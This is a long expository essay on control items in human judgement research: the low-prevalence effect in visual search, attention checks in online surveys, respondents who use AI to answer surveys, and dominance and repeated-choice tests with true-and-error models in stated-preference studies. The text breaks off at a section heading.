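Observers tend to miss more targets when targets become rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that used an artificial baggage-screening task. When the researchers reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, the miss rate quadrupled. Many laboratories have since reproduced this result, known as the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the frequency of targets can raise miss rates from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

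Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between a condition in which targets were rare, usually on 2 to 5 percent of trials, and one in which they appeared about half the time. On average, observers' criteria were 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, a very large difference. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from no difference. The shift in criterion may be overstated, because smaller studies reported larger effects and the team could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the qualifying comparisons. But even the low end of the range they predict for future studies is a shift towards stricter criteria.

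Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, with banned items common only in the fourth. The screeners detected the items better in that set, and Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Chen and Howe note that the screeners' criterion became looser, but their sensitivity also improved. A similar study of laboratory staff who check for cervical cancer had the same result. Rarity mostly affects the criterion, but it may also affect how well some professionals can see the target.

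Observers also seem to track how common each type of target is. In a game with 78 kinds of illegal item, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

Boredom may also explain some of these misses, which would make them lapses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens. The T appeared on 10 percent of screens for one group and 50 percent for the other. After a quarter of the screens, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the model that best predicted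 misses included mind wandering but not how common the targets were.

Dewis and colleagues still think that rarity has some direct effect, partly because other models did almost as well. The false alarms also suggest that mind wandering cannot be the whole explanation. People in their experiment raised more false alarms when their minds wandered, but Cox (2026) points out in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rare targets usually lead to fewer. Inattention does not explain that decrease, but a stricter criterion for reporting a target does.

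### Inserted targets change how people search

If rare targets make observers strict, adding more targets should make them less so. Wolfe and colleagues tested this in 2007 with 1,000 simulated bags, 20 of which contained a target. Among these they inserted ten blocks of 40 bags, with targets in half the bags, for another 200 targets. They gave feedback only in the inserted blocks. Observers no longer missed unusually many of the ordinary targets, but they raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same.

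Chen and Howe tried something similar for breast screening. Their observers, mostly students, looked for fuzzy discs that represented malignant tumours and appeared in 4 percent of ordinary images. They then added about five catch trials for every seven ordinary images. Every catch trial contained a disc, which raised the overall share of images with discs to 44 percent. They told the observers about these trials because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. On the ordinary images, observers found more discs, but false alarms almost tripled to around 20 percent, and sensitivity did not improve. The comparison is imperfect because two observers viewed each image in the condition without catch trials, but only one did in the condition with them. Still, the criterion moved in the expected direction even though observers knew that the extra targets were artificial.

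The effect can be limited to targets that resemble the inserted ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people looked for either a T or an O, each of which appeared on 10 percent of 150 ordinary screens. The researchers mixed in 50 screens that always had a target. When all 50 showed the same letter, people found more of that letter on the ordinary screens but no more of the other one. In a version with eye tracking, people looked first at shapes similar to the more frequently inserted letter. In a further experiment, people improved even without feedback on the inserted screens, so seeing more targets was enough. False alarms were too rare in these experiments for the researchers to calculate d′ and c, but they suspect that sensitivity improved.

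These results mean that TIP affects the performance it measures. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, about one bag in 34 contained a fictional threat, so nearly every bomb or gun that a screener found was fictional. The hit rate therefore measures how well screeners perform when they expect threats about that often. If the airport turned the software off, screeners would probably miss a larger share of real threats, but the airport could no longer measure the drop. Becker and colleagues mention research in which airports with TIP detected more threats than airports without it. That is consistent with TIP improving detection, although the airports may have differed in other ways.

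This side effect is welcome at an airport, where one purpose of TIP is to encourage screeners to expect threats. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once they learn that the system added no fictional threat to it.

The side effect biases the results of a researcher who only wants to measure an error rate, and avoiding it takes many more control items. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bags contain a real target. Adding 50 known positives raises the share of bags with a target from 1 percent to 5.7 percent. To keep it at 1 percent, the researcher would also have to add 4,950 bags known to be harmless.

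### Blank trials and slower responses

Blank catch trials have the opposite effect on the mixture, because they make the stimulus less common. In response-time experiments, participants should do nothing on a blank trial, and researchers have assumed that including more blank trials makes people more cautious on the others. Lerche and Janczyk (2023), in *The influence of catch trials on response caution*, examined this assumption with a diffusion model. The model treats a choice between two answers as a running total of noisy evidence, which drifts up or down until it reaches one of two boundaries and the person responds. A cautious person sets the boundaries further apart, and so takes longer but makes fewer errors. The model also estimates how quickly evidence accumulates and how much of the response time is non-decision time, such as the time spent taking in the stimulus and moving a finger.

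Lerche and Janczyk reanalysed data from an earlier experiment and ran a new one in which they varied the proportion of catch trials. In both, non-decision times were longer when there were more catch trials, while the effects on caution and on the speed of evidence accumulation were less clear. They suggest that people who see more blank catch trials may get less practice at making the choice. Slower answers in a session with many catch trials are therefore weak evidence that people are thinking more carefully.

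### When the category itself shifts

In the search tasks, a target is either present or absent. David Levari and colleagues (2018) studied judgements in which people have more freedom over where a category begins. Participants judged a long series of items, one at a time. Some decided whether faces were threatening, and others whether proposals for scientific studies were ethical. When the researchers made clearly threatening faces rarer, people began to call more of the ambiguous faces threatening. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people began to reject proposals they would have accepted before. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. It is roughly the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, because people become more willing to apply the label as clear examples become rarer.

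Feedback seems to determine which of the two effects occurs. Caruso and colleagues describe follow-up experiments by Lyu and colleagues, who reproduced the concept change when they gave no feedback but found the low-prevalence effect when they told people whether each answer was correct. Wolfe found a similar pattern with images of skin lesions, although the concept change was weak. In more recent studies of road hazards and cancerous blood cells, withholding feedback stopped people from becoming stricter about rare targets but did not reliably make them more lenient. Concept change therefore has support in sorting tasks but does not seem to occur in every search for rare targets.

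Control items could push opinions in either direction. A survey about research ethics might include several outrageous proposals as attention checks. If concept change also works in reverse, borderline proposals will seem more acceptable by comparison, and respondents will reject fewer of them. But if the survey also tells respondents when they have answered a check correctly, they may expect unethical proposals and reject more, much as Wolfe's observers reported more targets after the inserted blocks.

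Researchers can't check a respondent's judgment of a borderline proposal the way security staff can check a screener's judgment by opening the bag. A respondent who accepts the proposal early in the survey and rejects it later may have been sincere both times, because they compared it with different proposals. If the researcher used it as a repeated item, they would count the change as an inconsistency.

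## Attention checks in online surveys

Survey researchers mostly prefer attention checks that request a specific action or have an obvious factual answer. Such checks have become common as surveys have moved online, where nobody supervises respondents and many take part mainly for a small payment. Few researchers would use an outrageous proposal as a check, because a respondent might sincerely support it.

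### Three kinds of check

Rettig and Blom (2024) divide the items written for this purpose into three kinds. The simplest is the instructed-response item, which tells the respondent which answer to give. Kung, Kwok and Brown (2018), in *Are Attention Check Questions a Threat to Scale Validity?*, give the example "please select four for this item". The item appears in a grid of ordinary statements and uses the same response options. Gummer, Roßmann and Silber (2021) describe it as easy to implement. On a five-point scale, someone who picks answers at random has a one-in-five chance of passing.

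A bogus item has only one sensible answer. Hauser, Sunderrajan and colleagues (2016), in *Prior Exposure to Instructional Manipulation Checks does not Attenuate Survey Context Effects*, quote the item "While watching television, have you ever had a fatal heart attack?" Anyone who gives an answer other than "never" was presumably not reading the question.

An instructional manipulation check looks like an ordinary question under a long block of instructions, but the instructions tell the respondent to ignore the question and do something else. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced it in *Instructional manipulation checks* with what looks like a question about which sports people play. The instructions say to skip the list and click on the page's title. Respondents who click at random will almost never pass, and neither will those who answer the sports question carefully without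 reading the instructions.

Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted to detect satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer to save effort. They first gave a paper version of their attention check to three groups of students. Among students with no particular interest in psychology, 29 percent failed, compared with 18 percent of those considering a degree in it and 14 percent of uninterested students who had a supervisor in the room. We would expect this pattern if failure reflects low effort.

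They then asked 213 people at New York University to imagine lying on a hot beach while a friend offers to fetch a can of soda. In one version the soda comes from a run-down grocery store, and in the other from a fancy resort. People usually say they would pay more for the resort's soda, but the versions differ by only a few words, so a respondent who skims could miss the difference. The sports check came afterwards, and 46 percent failed it.

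Across the whole sample, the source of the soda had no reliable effect on price. Among participants who passed the attention check, the average price was $3.04 for the resort and $2.05 for the store. Among those who failed, it was $2.43 and $3.05, but their answers varied too widely for the reversal to be informative. These results are weaker evidence that the two groups differed than they seem, because the direct test of that difference was not significant, and an effect can be clear in one group and unclear in another without the groups really differing.

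A second experiment, with 144 people, provides better evidence. This time the check came first, and anyone who failed had to repeat it until they passed. Fifty people failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the second attempt. The 50 who had initially failed then offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the store's, much like everyone else. If they sincerely didn't care where a drink comes from, reading more carefully would not have created that gap. On this question at least, they probably had ordinary preferences that careless reading would have hidden.

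But failure rates depend heavily on the check. Only about 7 percent of more than 1,000 students failed a shorter check by Oppenheimer and colleagues, which asked them to click on a blue dot instead of a rating scale. Morning Consult's *Using Effective Attention Checks in Surveys* describes a larger comparison, in which one survey included several kinds of check and let everyone continue whatever they answered. The checks' failure rates ranged from less than 1 percent to well over 50 percent.

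Failure rates also depend on the respondents and their circumstances. When Hauser and colleagues gave a version of the sports check to 798 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, only 6.5 percent failed. Those workers need good ratings to get more work, so they had reason to read closely. Gummer and colleagues also found that respondents' inattention varied partly with the context in which they completed a survey. A failure rate is therefore hard to interpret as a lapse rate (λ) that stays constant for a respondent across items.

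### Why attentive people fail and careless people pass

One well-known bogus item is the statement "I am paid biweekly by leprechauns". Paul Curran and Kelsey Hauser (2019) asked people in two samples to talk through their answers to such items, and found that some had valid reasons for the "wrong" response. Rosenzweig, Edelman and Moss, writing for the research company CloudResearch, describe respondents who agreed because they were paid every two weeks, though not by leprechauns. Others were not sure what "parabanjology" was, but thought it sounded interesting and didn't want to rule it out.

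Some people who failed a bogus item had read it, but they focused on a different part of the sentence than the researcher intended, or assumed an invented subject might be real. Curran and Hauser found that such justifications were occasional and much more common for some items than others. Items developed specifically as checks tended to work better than improvised ones. It would therefore make sense to test a new bogus item on people who can explain their answers before using it to exclude anyone.

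Some respondents understand an instruction to choose "strongly disagree" but refuse to follow it. Silber and colleagues, in *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions*, found that most respondents passed an instructed-response item, but that 61 percent of those who failed seemed to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying. Failing a check therefore doesn't always mean that a respondent wasn't paying attention.

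More respondents passed the attention check when Silber and colleagues gave an understandable reason for the request. *Comparing Types of Attentiveness Measures* (Lundmark, Silber and colleagues, 2023) includes an item with such a reason, which is to make sure that "an attentive person" and not a computer program is answering.

Misunderstanding is harder to recognise from the answer alone. In *Do Instructional Manipulation Checks Measure Inattention or Miscomprehension?*, Babakhani, Paas and Dolnicar (2022) tracked the eye movements of 21 university staff and students as they completed a questionnaire about travel. It contained an 11-word check and a 105-word check, both telling people not to answer. All 21 passed the shorter check, but six failed the longer one.

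The six who failed spent slightly more time reading on average than those who passed (23.4 seconds compared with 21.5), although the difference was not significant. Inattention should have made them spend less. Their eye fixations were also longer, which usually indicates more effort. Four of the six had read the instructions thoroughly, while the other two had skipped large parts. One man, who spent 60 seconds on the page, said afterwards that he had read the instruction twice and had been thinking about his last holiday and making sure he had ticked all his activities. One person who passed spent only about seven seconds.

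A study of 21 people is too small to show how common this is, and people who know they are on camera may read more carefully than usual. But all the participants had university degrees, so misunderstanding is probably at least as common in the general public. Babakhani and colleagues suggest recording how long people spend on a check. A quick failure would suggest inattention, while a slow one would suggest a misunderstanding. This seems useful as a rough guide, although someone could also be slow because they stopped to answer the phone.

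What a researcher should do next depends on why a participant failed the check. Someone who misunderstands a long instruction may also misunderstand the target items, so their answers could still be unreliable, but clearer wording might fix the problem. The retry method does not distinguish confusion from carelessness, because telling people that they have failed reveals that there was a trick, which helps both kinds of reader.

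Careless respondents can also pass attention checks. Kay (2025) examined pairs of statements with opposite meanings on Mechanical Turk. People who agree with one statement should tend to disagree with the other, but the answers were positively correlated, and common attention checks did not solve the problem. This can happen when respondents choose the same option all the way down a page. Some of them may notice an instruction that stands out from the other items, follow it, and then go back to choosing the same option.

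### Whether checks change later answers

A trap question may also make people more suspicious of the questions that follow it. *Online survey researchers should be cautious with trick questions* (Wadley, 2015) describes two 2015 experiments in which David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz tested this. In the first, people completed an instructional manipulation check and the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In one problem, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and people have to work out how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Many people think of 100 minutes, but the answer is 5.

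In Hauser and Schwarz's first experiment, half the participants took a maths test before seeing a trap question, and half took it afterwards. Those who had already seen the trap scored higher on the test. In the second experiment, seeing the trap first also reduced biased thinking on a reasoning task and led to more correct answers. Hauser and Schwarz concluded that trap questions make people think harder to avoid being tricked again.

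This helps a researcher who wants to know how well people can reason, but a pollster usually wants to know what people think in everyday life. If a check puts respondents on guard, their answers may no longer represent those of a public that has not seen the check. The hit rates of airport screeners who see many fictional threats have the same limitation.

Hauser and colleagues then tested whether trap questions also affect answers to ordinary survey questions. In two surveys, they placed a trap question before or after twelve small experiments on the effects of wording and format. Seven experiments concerned signs of low effort, such as choosing whichever option comes first. For example, 49 percent of people said the government should make sure everyone has adequate housing when that option was listed first, but only 36 percent did when it was listed second. If a trap makes people more careful,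 this gap should shrink when the trap comes before the question.

The other five concerned how people use context to work out what a researcher means. One asked about an invented "Data Sharing Act". Support was 46.5 percent among people who had just answered a question about Google giving users control of their data, but only 9.1 percent among those who had just answered one about the government collecting private emails. A trap could strengthen this effect by making people attend more closely to the surrounding questions, or weaken it by making them stop trusting the researcher to provide helpful context.

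Most of the familiar effects appeared, and moving the trap made no clear difference to eleven of the twelve. In the exception, the range of answers offered for daily television viewing influenced how important people thought television was in their leisure time, but only when the trap came last. The evidence for that exception was weak (p = 0.075), and chance would produce about one such result in twelve tests. In the experiments on context, greater attention and reduced trust might have cancelled each other out. This doesn't explain the results for signs of low effort, which greater attention should have reduced but did not.

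Kung and colleagues tested whether attention checks change people's answers to a standard personality-style questionnaire. They used a 24-item scale of conduct at work, which asks people how far they agree with statements such as that they help absent colleagues. Two studies, with 816 participants in total, compared people who received a check with people who did not. In one study, the check was two instructed-response items within the scale, and the average answer on the seven-point scale was 5.64 with them and 5.54 without. In the other, it was an instructional manipulation check before the scale, and the averages were 5.33 with it and 5.29 without.

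They also tested whether the checks changed how people understood the scale. If a check changed what a statement meant to respondents, that statement's relationship with the other statements should change too. These relationships were similar with and without checks. However, in the first study, people with the same overall level of the trait rated one statement differently depending on whether they had seen the checks.

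These results make a large distortion unlikely, but a 95 percent interval around the first difference would extend to about a third of a standard deviation, so a modest shift remains possible. The comparison is also slightly uneven because, in each study, Kung and colleagues removed 21 people who had failed a check but could not remove similar people from the group that had no check. They report that keeping these people in did not change the overall pattern. Gummer and colleagues likewise found that seeing an instructed-response item neither improved nor worsened people's answers to the rest of a survey.

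The findings are compatible because the studies measured different outcomes. The 2015 experiments measured success on problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. The later studies measured opinions, self-reported behaviour and the effects of question format. Hauser and colleagues suggest that a trap makes people think harder only about questions that already look tricky, although they had not tested this directly. Putting a trap first is therefore a concern in studies of reasoning, but the evidence gives little reason to worry about it when using ordinary opinion scales.

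There is less evidence about difficult choices. Kung and colleagues note that many of their statements described concrete actions and left little room for interpretation. They suggest that a check might have more effect on complex or ambiguous items. A person who has just seen an attention check might examine two similar options for hidden defects and end up preferring a different one than they otherwise would. This could matter for comparisons of chatbot replies, which sometimes include attention checks, but none of these studies measured it.

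### Excluding people who fail

Researchers usually delete the answers of respondents who fail a check. This can change who the sample represents, because some groups fail more often than others. Babakhani and colleagues cite earlier studies in which less educated respondents were more likely to fail instructional manipulation checks.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey about a proposed tax, 600 with a degree and 400 without. If 90 percent of graduates and 60 percent of the others pass an attention check, and the researcher drops everyone who fails, 540 graduates and 240 others remain. The share of graduates rises from 60 to 69 percent. If 40 percent of graduates and 70 percent of the others support the tax, whether or not they pass the check, the survey's estimate of support falls from 52 to 49 percent.

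The bias can be worse in an experiment. Suppose 200 people read an argument for the tax, half in a short version and half in a long one, and the length has no effect on anyone's opinion. In each group, 50 people are interested in politics, and 40 of them support the tax. The other 50 are not interested, and 10 of them support it. Support is therefore 50 percent in both groups.

Now suppose the researcher puts an attention check at the end. Everyone passes after the short version, but half of the uninterested people lose patience with the long one and fail. Excluding them leaves 75 people in the long-version group, 45 of whom support the tax. Support in that group is 60 percent, compared with 50 percent in the other, so the longer argument seems to have persuaded people. Random assignment had made the two groups comparable, but after the exclusions they no longer are.

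Placing the check before the argument avoids this bias, because people don't yet know which version they will read and should fail at similar rates in both groups. The result then describes only attentive people, but the comparison between versions is fair. An early check could put people on guard, but for ordinary opinion questions, the studies of whether checks change how people answer suggest that this is usually the smaller risk.

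Exclusion does not always matter. Gummer and colleagues found that removing inattentive respondents did not alter their substantive results. The soda experiment also had its check at the end, but a difference of two or three words is unlikely to have affected who failed. Researchers can test for the problem in their own data by reporting results with and without the people who failed, and by comparing failure rates between experimental groups.

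Weighting can restore the sample's composition. In the tax survey, the researcher could count each remaining graduate as 1.11 people and each remaining non-graduate as 1.67. The groups would then have their original sizes, and the estimate would return to 52 percent. But this works only if, within each group, the people who passed the check have similar opinions to those who failed. If many of the missing non-graduates refused the check because they dislike being told what to do, and they dislike taxes for the same reason, weighting by education would still leave their views underrepresented.

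Researchers can also measure attentiveness in degrees and keep every respondent. *Analyze the Attentive & Bypass Bias* does this with mock vignettes, which are short articles on subjects such as shipping rules or stadium licences. After reading one, the respondent answers up to three factual questions about it and is scored from 0 to 3. In a sample from the survey marketplace Lucid, 46 percent answered all three correctly, 27 percent got two, 16 percent got one and 11 percent got none. A pass mark would have grouped people with quite different scores together.

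With these scores, a researcher can estimate an experiment's effect separately at each level of attentiveness. If the effect is close to zero among people who scored 0 and grows with each additional correct answer, inattention may be weakening the overall result. Alternatively, the more attentive people may be better educated and respond differently for that reason.

Scores also depend on how difficult the questions are. After reading an article on voter registration, 81 percent of respondents in another sample correctly identified its topic, but only 36 percent identified the organisation it quoted. Random guessing among the five options would have produced 20 percent. The correction for guessing used in perception experiments suggests that only about 20 percent knew the answer. The article required university-level reading, and some people may have read it carefully and forgotten the name.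 A graded score avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it still combines attention with memory and reading skill.

### Respondents who use AI

All these interpretations assume that the person who took the survey also answered the check, but respondents can now have an AI system answer some or all of the questions. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 reported seeing answers that AI had produced. This proportion may not be typical, because the researchers volunteered, and it excludes undetected cases. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

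Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked directly for AI use among respondents. In July and August 2025, they ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform popular with academic researchers. They flagged respondents for suspected AI use based on signs such as repeated copying and pasting, and on respondents' own admissions. They flagged 8 percent of respondents on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Mechanical Turk.

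Each of these groups had only about 50 people, so by the Wilson formula the true rates could be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent on Prolific and from 71 to 91 percent on Mechanical Turk. The gap between the platforms is still far too large to be due to chance in sampling. The figures are less certain as measures of AI use, because Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions. They also counted anyone who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer, which could include a person who only wanted help with grammar.

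Both papers report that AI systems can pass typical attention checks, which removes much of the reason for using the checks. A pass is evidence of careful reading only because careless people are less likely to pass. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 respondents are careful and 95 percent of them pass, while only 20 percent of the 300 careless ones do. Then 665 careful respondents and 60 careless ones pass, so 92 percent of those who pass are careful. If all the careless respondents use an AI system that passes 95 percent of the time, 285 of them pass. Only 70 percent of those who pass are then careful, the same percentage as before the check.

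Respondents who pass an attention check with the help of AI are not necessarily careless, since a careful respondent might use it to translate a question or tidy up a sentence. Passing shows only that the respondent or the AI processed the instruction correctly, not that the respondent has read the other questions or has any opinion about them.

Attention checks still have some use. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question that tested whether people had understood an explanatory paragraph. Three leading AI systems answered it correctly, but only 67 percent of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91 percent of the others. Xu and Malkin think some people used AI for the written answers but answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, without much care.

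This would be another failure of the transfer assumption. If a person answers the check but an AI system writes the opinions, the check measures the attention of someone who did not write them. If the AI system answers the check and the person clicks through the opinions, passing is no evidence that the person answered carefully. The survey also took place before AI agents that can operate a web browser were widely available. When such an agent completes the whole questionnaire, there may be no human answers to assess, although the agents that Xu and Malkin tested often identified themselves as AI and declined to continue.

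Preventing AI use doesn't guarantee careful answers. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5 percent of respondents still used AI. Poor answers also became more visible, with 29 percent of respondents giving them to the open questions. One replied "traffic jam" when asked how to handle data. On Prolific, none of the 50 respondents who were asked not to use AI were suspected of using it, compared with four in the group that wasn't asked, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

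The suspected AI users were also more comfortable than other respondents with drones capturing their image in private spaces such as bedrooms, and less supportive of strict rules for the data. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether these answers came from an AI system's biases or from careless clicking. Some may have been sincere, since a person who is relaxed about privacy might be more willing to paste a survey into a chatbot. Deleting all the suspected answers would remove those people's views too.

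## Dominated and repeated choices in studies of stated preference

Economists face the problem of deleting sincere answers even when all their respondents are human. Drug regulators want to know how patients weigh benefits against risks, often for treatments not yet on sale. Economists therefore ask people what they would choose, and call the answers stated preferences. In health research they mostly use discrete choice experiments, in which respondents choose between options that differ in several attributes, such as a drug's effectiveness, side effects and price. Economists use many such choices to estimate how much each attribute matters.

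Stated preference questions have no answer key, but economists can build control items from them by making one option plainly worse than the other or by asking the same question twice. According to *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, which reviewed articles on health, marketing, transport and the environment, these are the two most common tests of whether respondents' choices make sense.

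### The dominance test

Suppose drug A relieves pain in 80 percent of patients, causes nausea in 5 percent and costs $40 a month. Drug B relieves pain in 70 percent, causes nausea in 10 percent and costs $60. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one, so A dominates B. If a researcher uses this pair as a dominance test, anyone who picks B fails. The researcher needs to know that nobody wants more nausea, but not how much each respondent minds it.

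Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, reviewed 112 experiments published in 2015 and found dominance tests in 28. Some researchers used the tests to check that respondents understood the task, others to check that they were paying attention or choosing rationally. Researchers from 14 of the studies supplied their results. Across these studies, between 0 and 21 percent of respondents picked the supposedly dominated option. Only one study had a rate above 10 percent, and in that study neither option really dominated the other.

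Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* (2026) gives a higher figure of about 10 to 20 percent, which it attributes to *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* by Johnson, Yang and Reed (2019). They sent a testing program to researchers who had published choice experiments and received results for 55 data sets. The test with the most failures was stability, which checks whether people answer a repeated question the same way. A failure rate of a few percent therefore seems typical when one option clearly dominates, and people find it harder to give the same answer twice than to avoid a plainly worse option.

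Economists usually analyse these choices with a random utility model, which adds a random error to each option's value to the respondent, so some failures are expected. The most common version is the Bradley–Terry formula, with values in place of scores. If answers to the ordinary questions imply that A is worth two points more than B, about 12 percent of respondents should still pick B.

Tervonen and colleagues compared observed failure rates in 14 dominance tests with the rates the model predicted. Respondents failed less often than predicted in seven tests, about as often in five, and more often in two. Some of the predictions were easy to meet. One study had estimated its values so poorly that the model predicted nearly half of respondents would fail.

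Tervonen and colleagues suggest that fewer failures than predicted can be a sign of a well-designed study. But the result weakens the transfer assumption. In half of the tests, people made fewer errors on the dominated pair than their ordinary answers implied, so a researcher who used the test to estimate the error rate on ordinary questions would have underestimated it. In one study, respondents failed the test more often than expected but answered the other questions consistently, apparently because they paid less attention to the test.

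A dominated option can also be hard to spot. *Risky decision making* describes a choice between two gambles. The first has a 90 percent chance of paying $96, a 5 percent chance of $14 and a 5 percent chance of $12. The second has an 85 percent chance of $96, a 5 percent chance of $90 and a 10 percent chance of $12. The first gamble dominates the second, because they are equally likely to pay at least $90, but the first is more likely to pay $96 and less likely to pay only $12. Many students still chose the second, perhaps because it has two large prizes. They chose it much less often as the experiment went on, which suggests that many of the early choices were mistakes.

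### Deleting "irrational" answers

In 46 percent of the studies with a dominance test, researchers removed some participants for failing it, either alone or in combination with other tests. Lancsar and Louviere (2006) objected to this practice in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments*, questioning whether such researchers are investigating preferences or imposing them. They argue that some answers labelled irrational may not be, without claiming that every answer is rational. Deleting those answers can remove valid preferences, make the sample less representative and leave the researcher with less data.

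A survey might offer a choice between two dentists who are equally close and have the same waiting time, but one charges $60 for a filling and the other $90. A researcher who assumes that everyone prefers to pay less will mark the $90 dentist as dominated. But a respondent who has had a cheap filling fall out may take the higher price as a sign of better work. Tervonen and colleagues cite this kind of inference, from the cost of care to its quality, as a reason an apparently irrational choice may be sensible. If the researcher deletes everyone who reasons this way, the remaining data will exaggerate how many patients a dentist could attract by cutting prices.

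The respondent has failed the check because of an attribute missing from the question. Telling people that the dentists are equally skilled would help, if they believed it. Healthcare Economist mentions another possible hidden preference, for action over inaction, which might lead a patient to choose a treatment that is worse on paper than waiting. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle, in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, looked for such reasons by having people think aloud as they chose, which can reveal inferences that the recorded choice does not.

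Researchers have also excluded respondents who seem to decide on a single attribute, such as by always taking the cheapest option. This is usually called attribute dominance, which is unrelated to dominated options. A person on a tight budget might sincerely choose this way, but someone else might do it to finish quickly. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*, note that no standard exists for how many failed tests make a respondent's data unacceptable. In their data, a respondent had to follow one attribute on 8 to 10 questions, depending on the attribute, before their statistical model gave a 50% probability that the person belonged to the group who decided on it alone. They recommend treating failures as unexpected answers that need further inquiry.

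Excluding participants who fail these tests may often change the results little. Ten of the studies reviewed by Tervonen and colleagues compared results with and without the excluded participants, and none found much difference. But we would expect this when only a few percent fail, and we learn little from it about whether those people had reasons for their choices. Tervonen and colleagues warn that the excluded participants may differ from the rest, for example by being less comfortable with numbers, in which case excluding them would bias the sample.

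### The true-and-error model

When researchers repeat a question, they don't have to decide which answer is reasonable. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his collaborators analyse repeated answers with true-and-error models, in which each person has a true preference but sometimes reports the opposite. The simplest version assumes that a share p of people truly prefer option A and the rest prefer B. Everyone answers the question twice, and each answer is wrong with probability ε (the flip rate), independently of the other.

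Someone who prefers A will answer A both times by making no errors, with probability (1 − ε)². Someone who prefers B will do so only by making two errors, with probability ε². Adding the two groups gives

P(AA) = p(1 − ε)² + (1 − p)ε²

and, by the same reasoning,

P(BB) = pε² + (1 − p)(1 − ε)².

To answer A and then B, a person must make exactly one error. People who prefer A must make it the second time and people who prefer B the first time, and both have probability ε(1 − ε). The same is true of B followed by A. The total share of people who change their answer is therefore

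reversals = 2ε(1 − ε),

whatever the value of p. The researcher can work out the flip rate without knowing what anyone prefers.

Suppose 18 percent of respondents change their answer. Solving 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.18 gives ε = 0.10. (The equation has a second solution, 0.90, but that would mean that people nearly always report the opposite of what they want.) Now suppose that 66 percent of all answers favour A. Since the expected share is p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε, the true share is

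p = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε) = (0.66 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.70.

The considered-or-lapse model gives the same correction, with λ/2 in place of ε. But this method takes the flip rate from the target items, so the researcher doesn't need the transfer assumption. The calculation works for any repeated two-way choice, including comparisons of chatbot replies.

Repeating a question also helps researchers distinguish a rare preference from random error, although rarer preferences require more repeats. Out of 100 people in the example, 57 choose A twice, 25 choose B twice and 18 change their answer. About 24 of the 25 who choose B twice really prefer it. If only 2 percent of people preferred B, a single choice of B would reflect a real preference 16 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for two choices of B by the same person and 94 percent for three.

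Repetition alone cannot distinguish a preference from a consistent misunderstanding, but repeating a dominance test can help show whether violations are random slips. If 10 percent of respondents choose the dominated option because of independent slips, only about 1 percent should choose it twice. If they choose it because they take price as a sign of quality or have misread an attribute, nearly all of the 10 percent should choose it again. Birnbaum (2023) used this approach in *Dominance and transitivity*, having 220 people judge each problem four times to find out whether violations of dominance were real or the result of error.

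Birnbaum also allowed two flip rates for each problem, one for people who prefer A and one for people who prefer B. The simple model can go wrong when these differ. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer A and make errors 5 percent of the time, while the other 30 percent prefer B and make errors 20 percent of the time, perhaps because the case for B takes longer to understand. Then 72.5 percent of answers will favour A, and about 16 percent of people will change their answer. From these figures, the simple model estimates a flip rate of 9 percent and the share who truly prefer A as 77 percent, which is further from the true 70 percent than the uncorrected 72.5 percent. Detecting the problem takes at least three answers per person, because with only two, switches from A to B are still as common as switches from B to A.

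The other important assumption is that the true preference stays the same between the two answers. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume this only within a block of trials and allow preferences to change between blocks. They have reported people who reversed their choices on all 20 problems from one block to the next, which independent errors are very unlikely to produce. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, extended the model to preferences that drift over time. Repeating a question after a long gap therefore risks counting a change of mind as an error, while repeating it too soon may test the respondent's memory.

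### People who vary their answers on purpose

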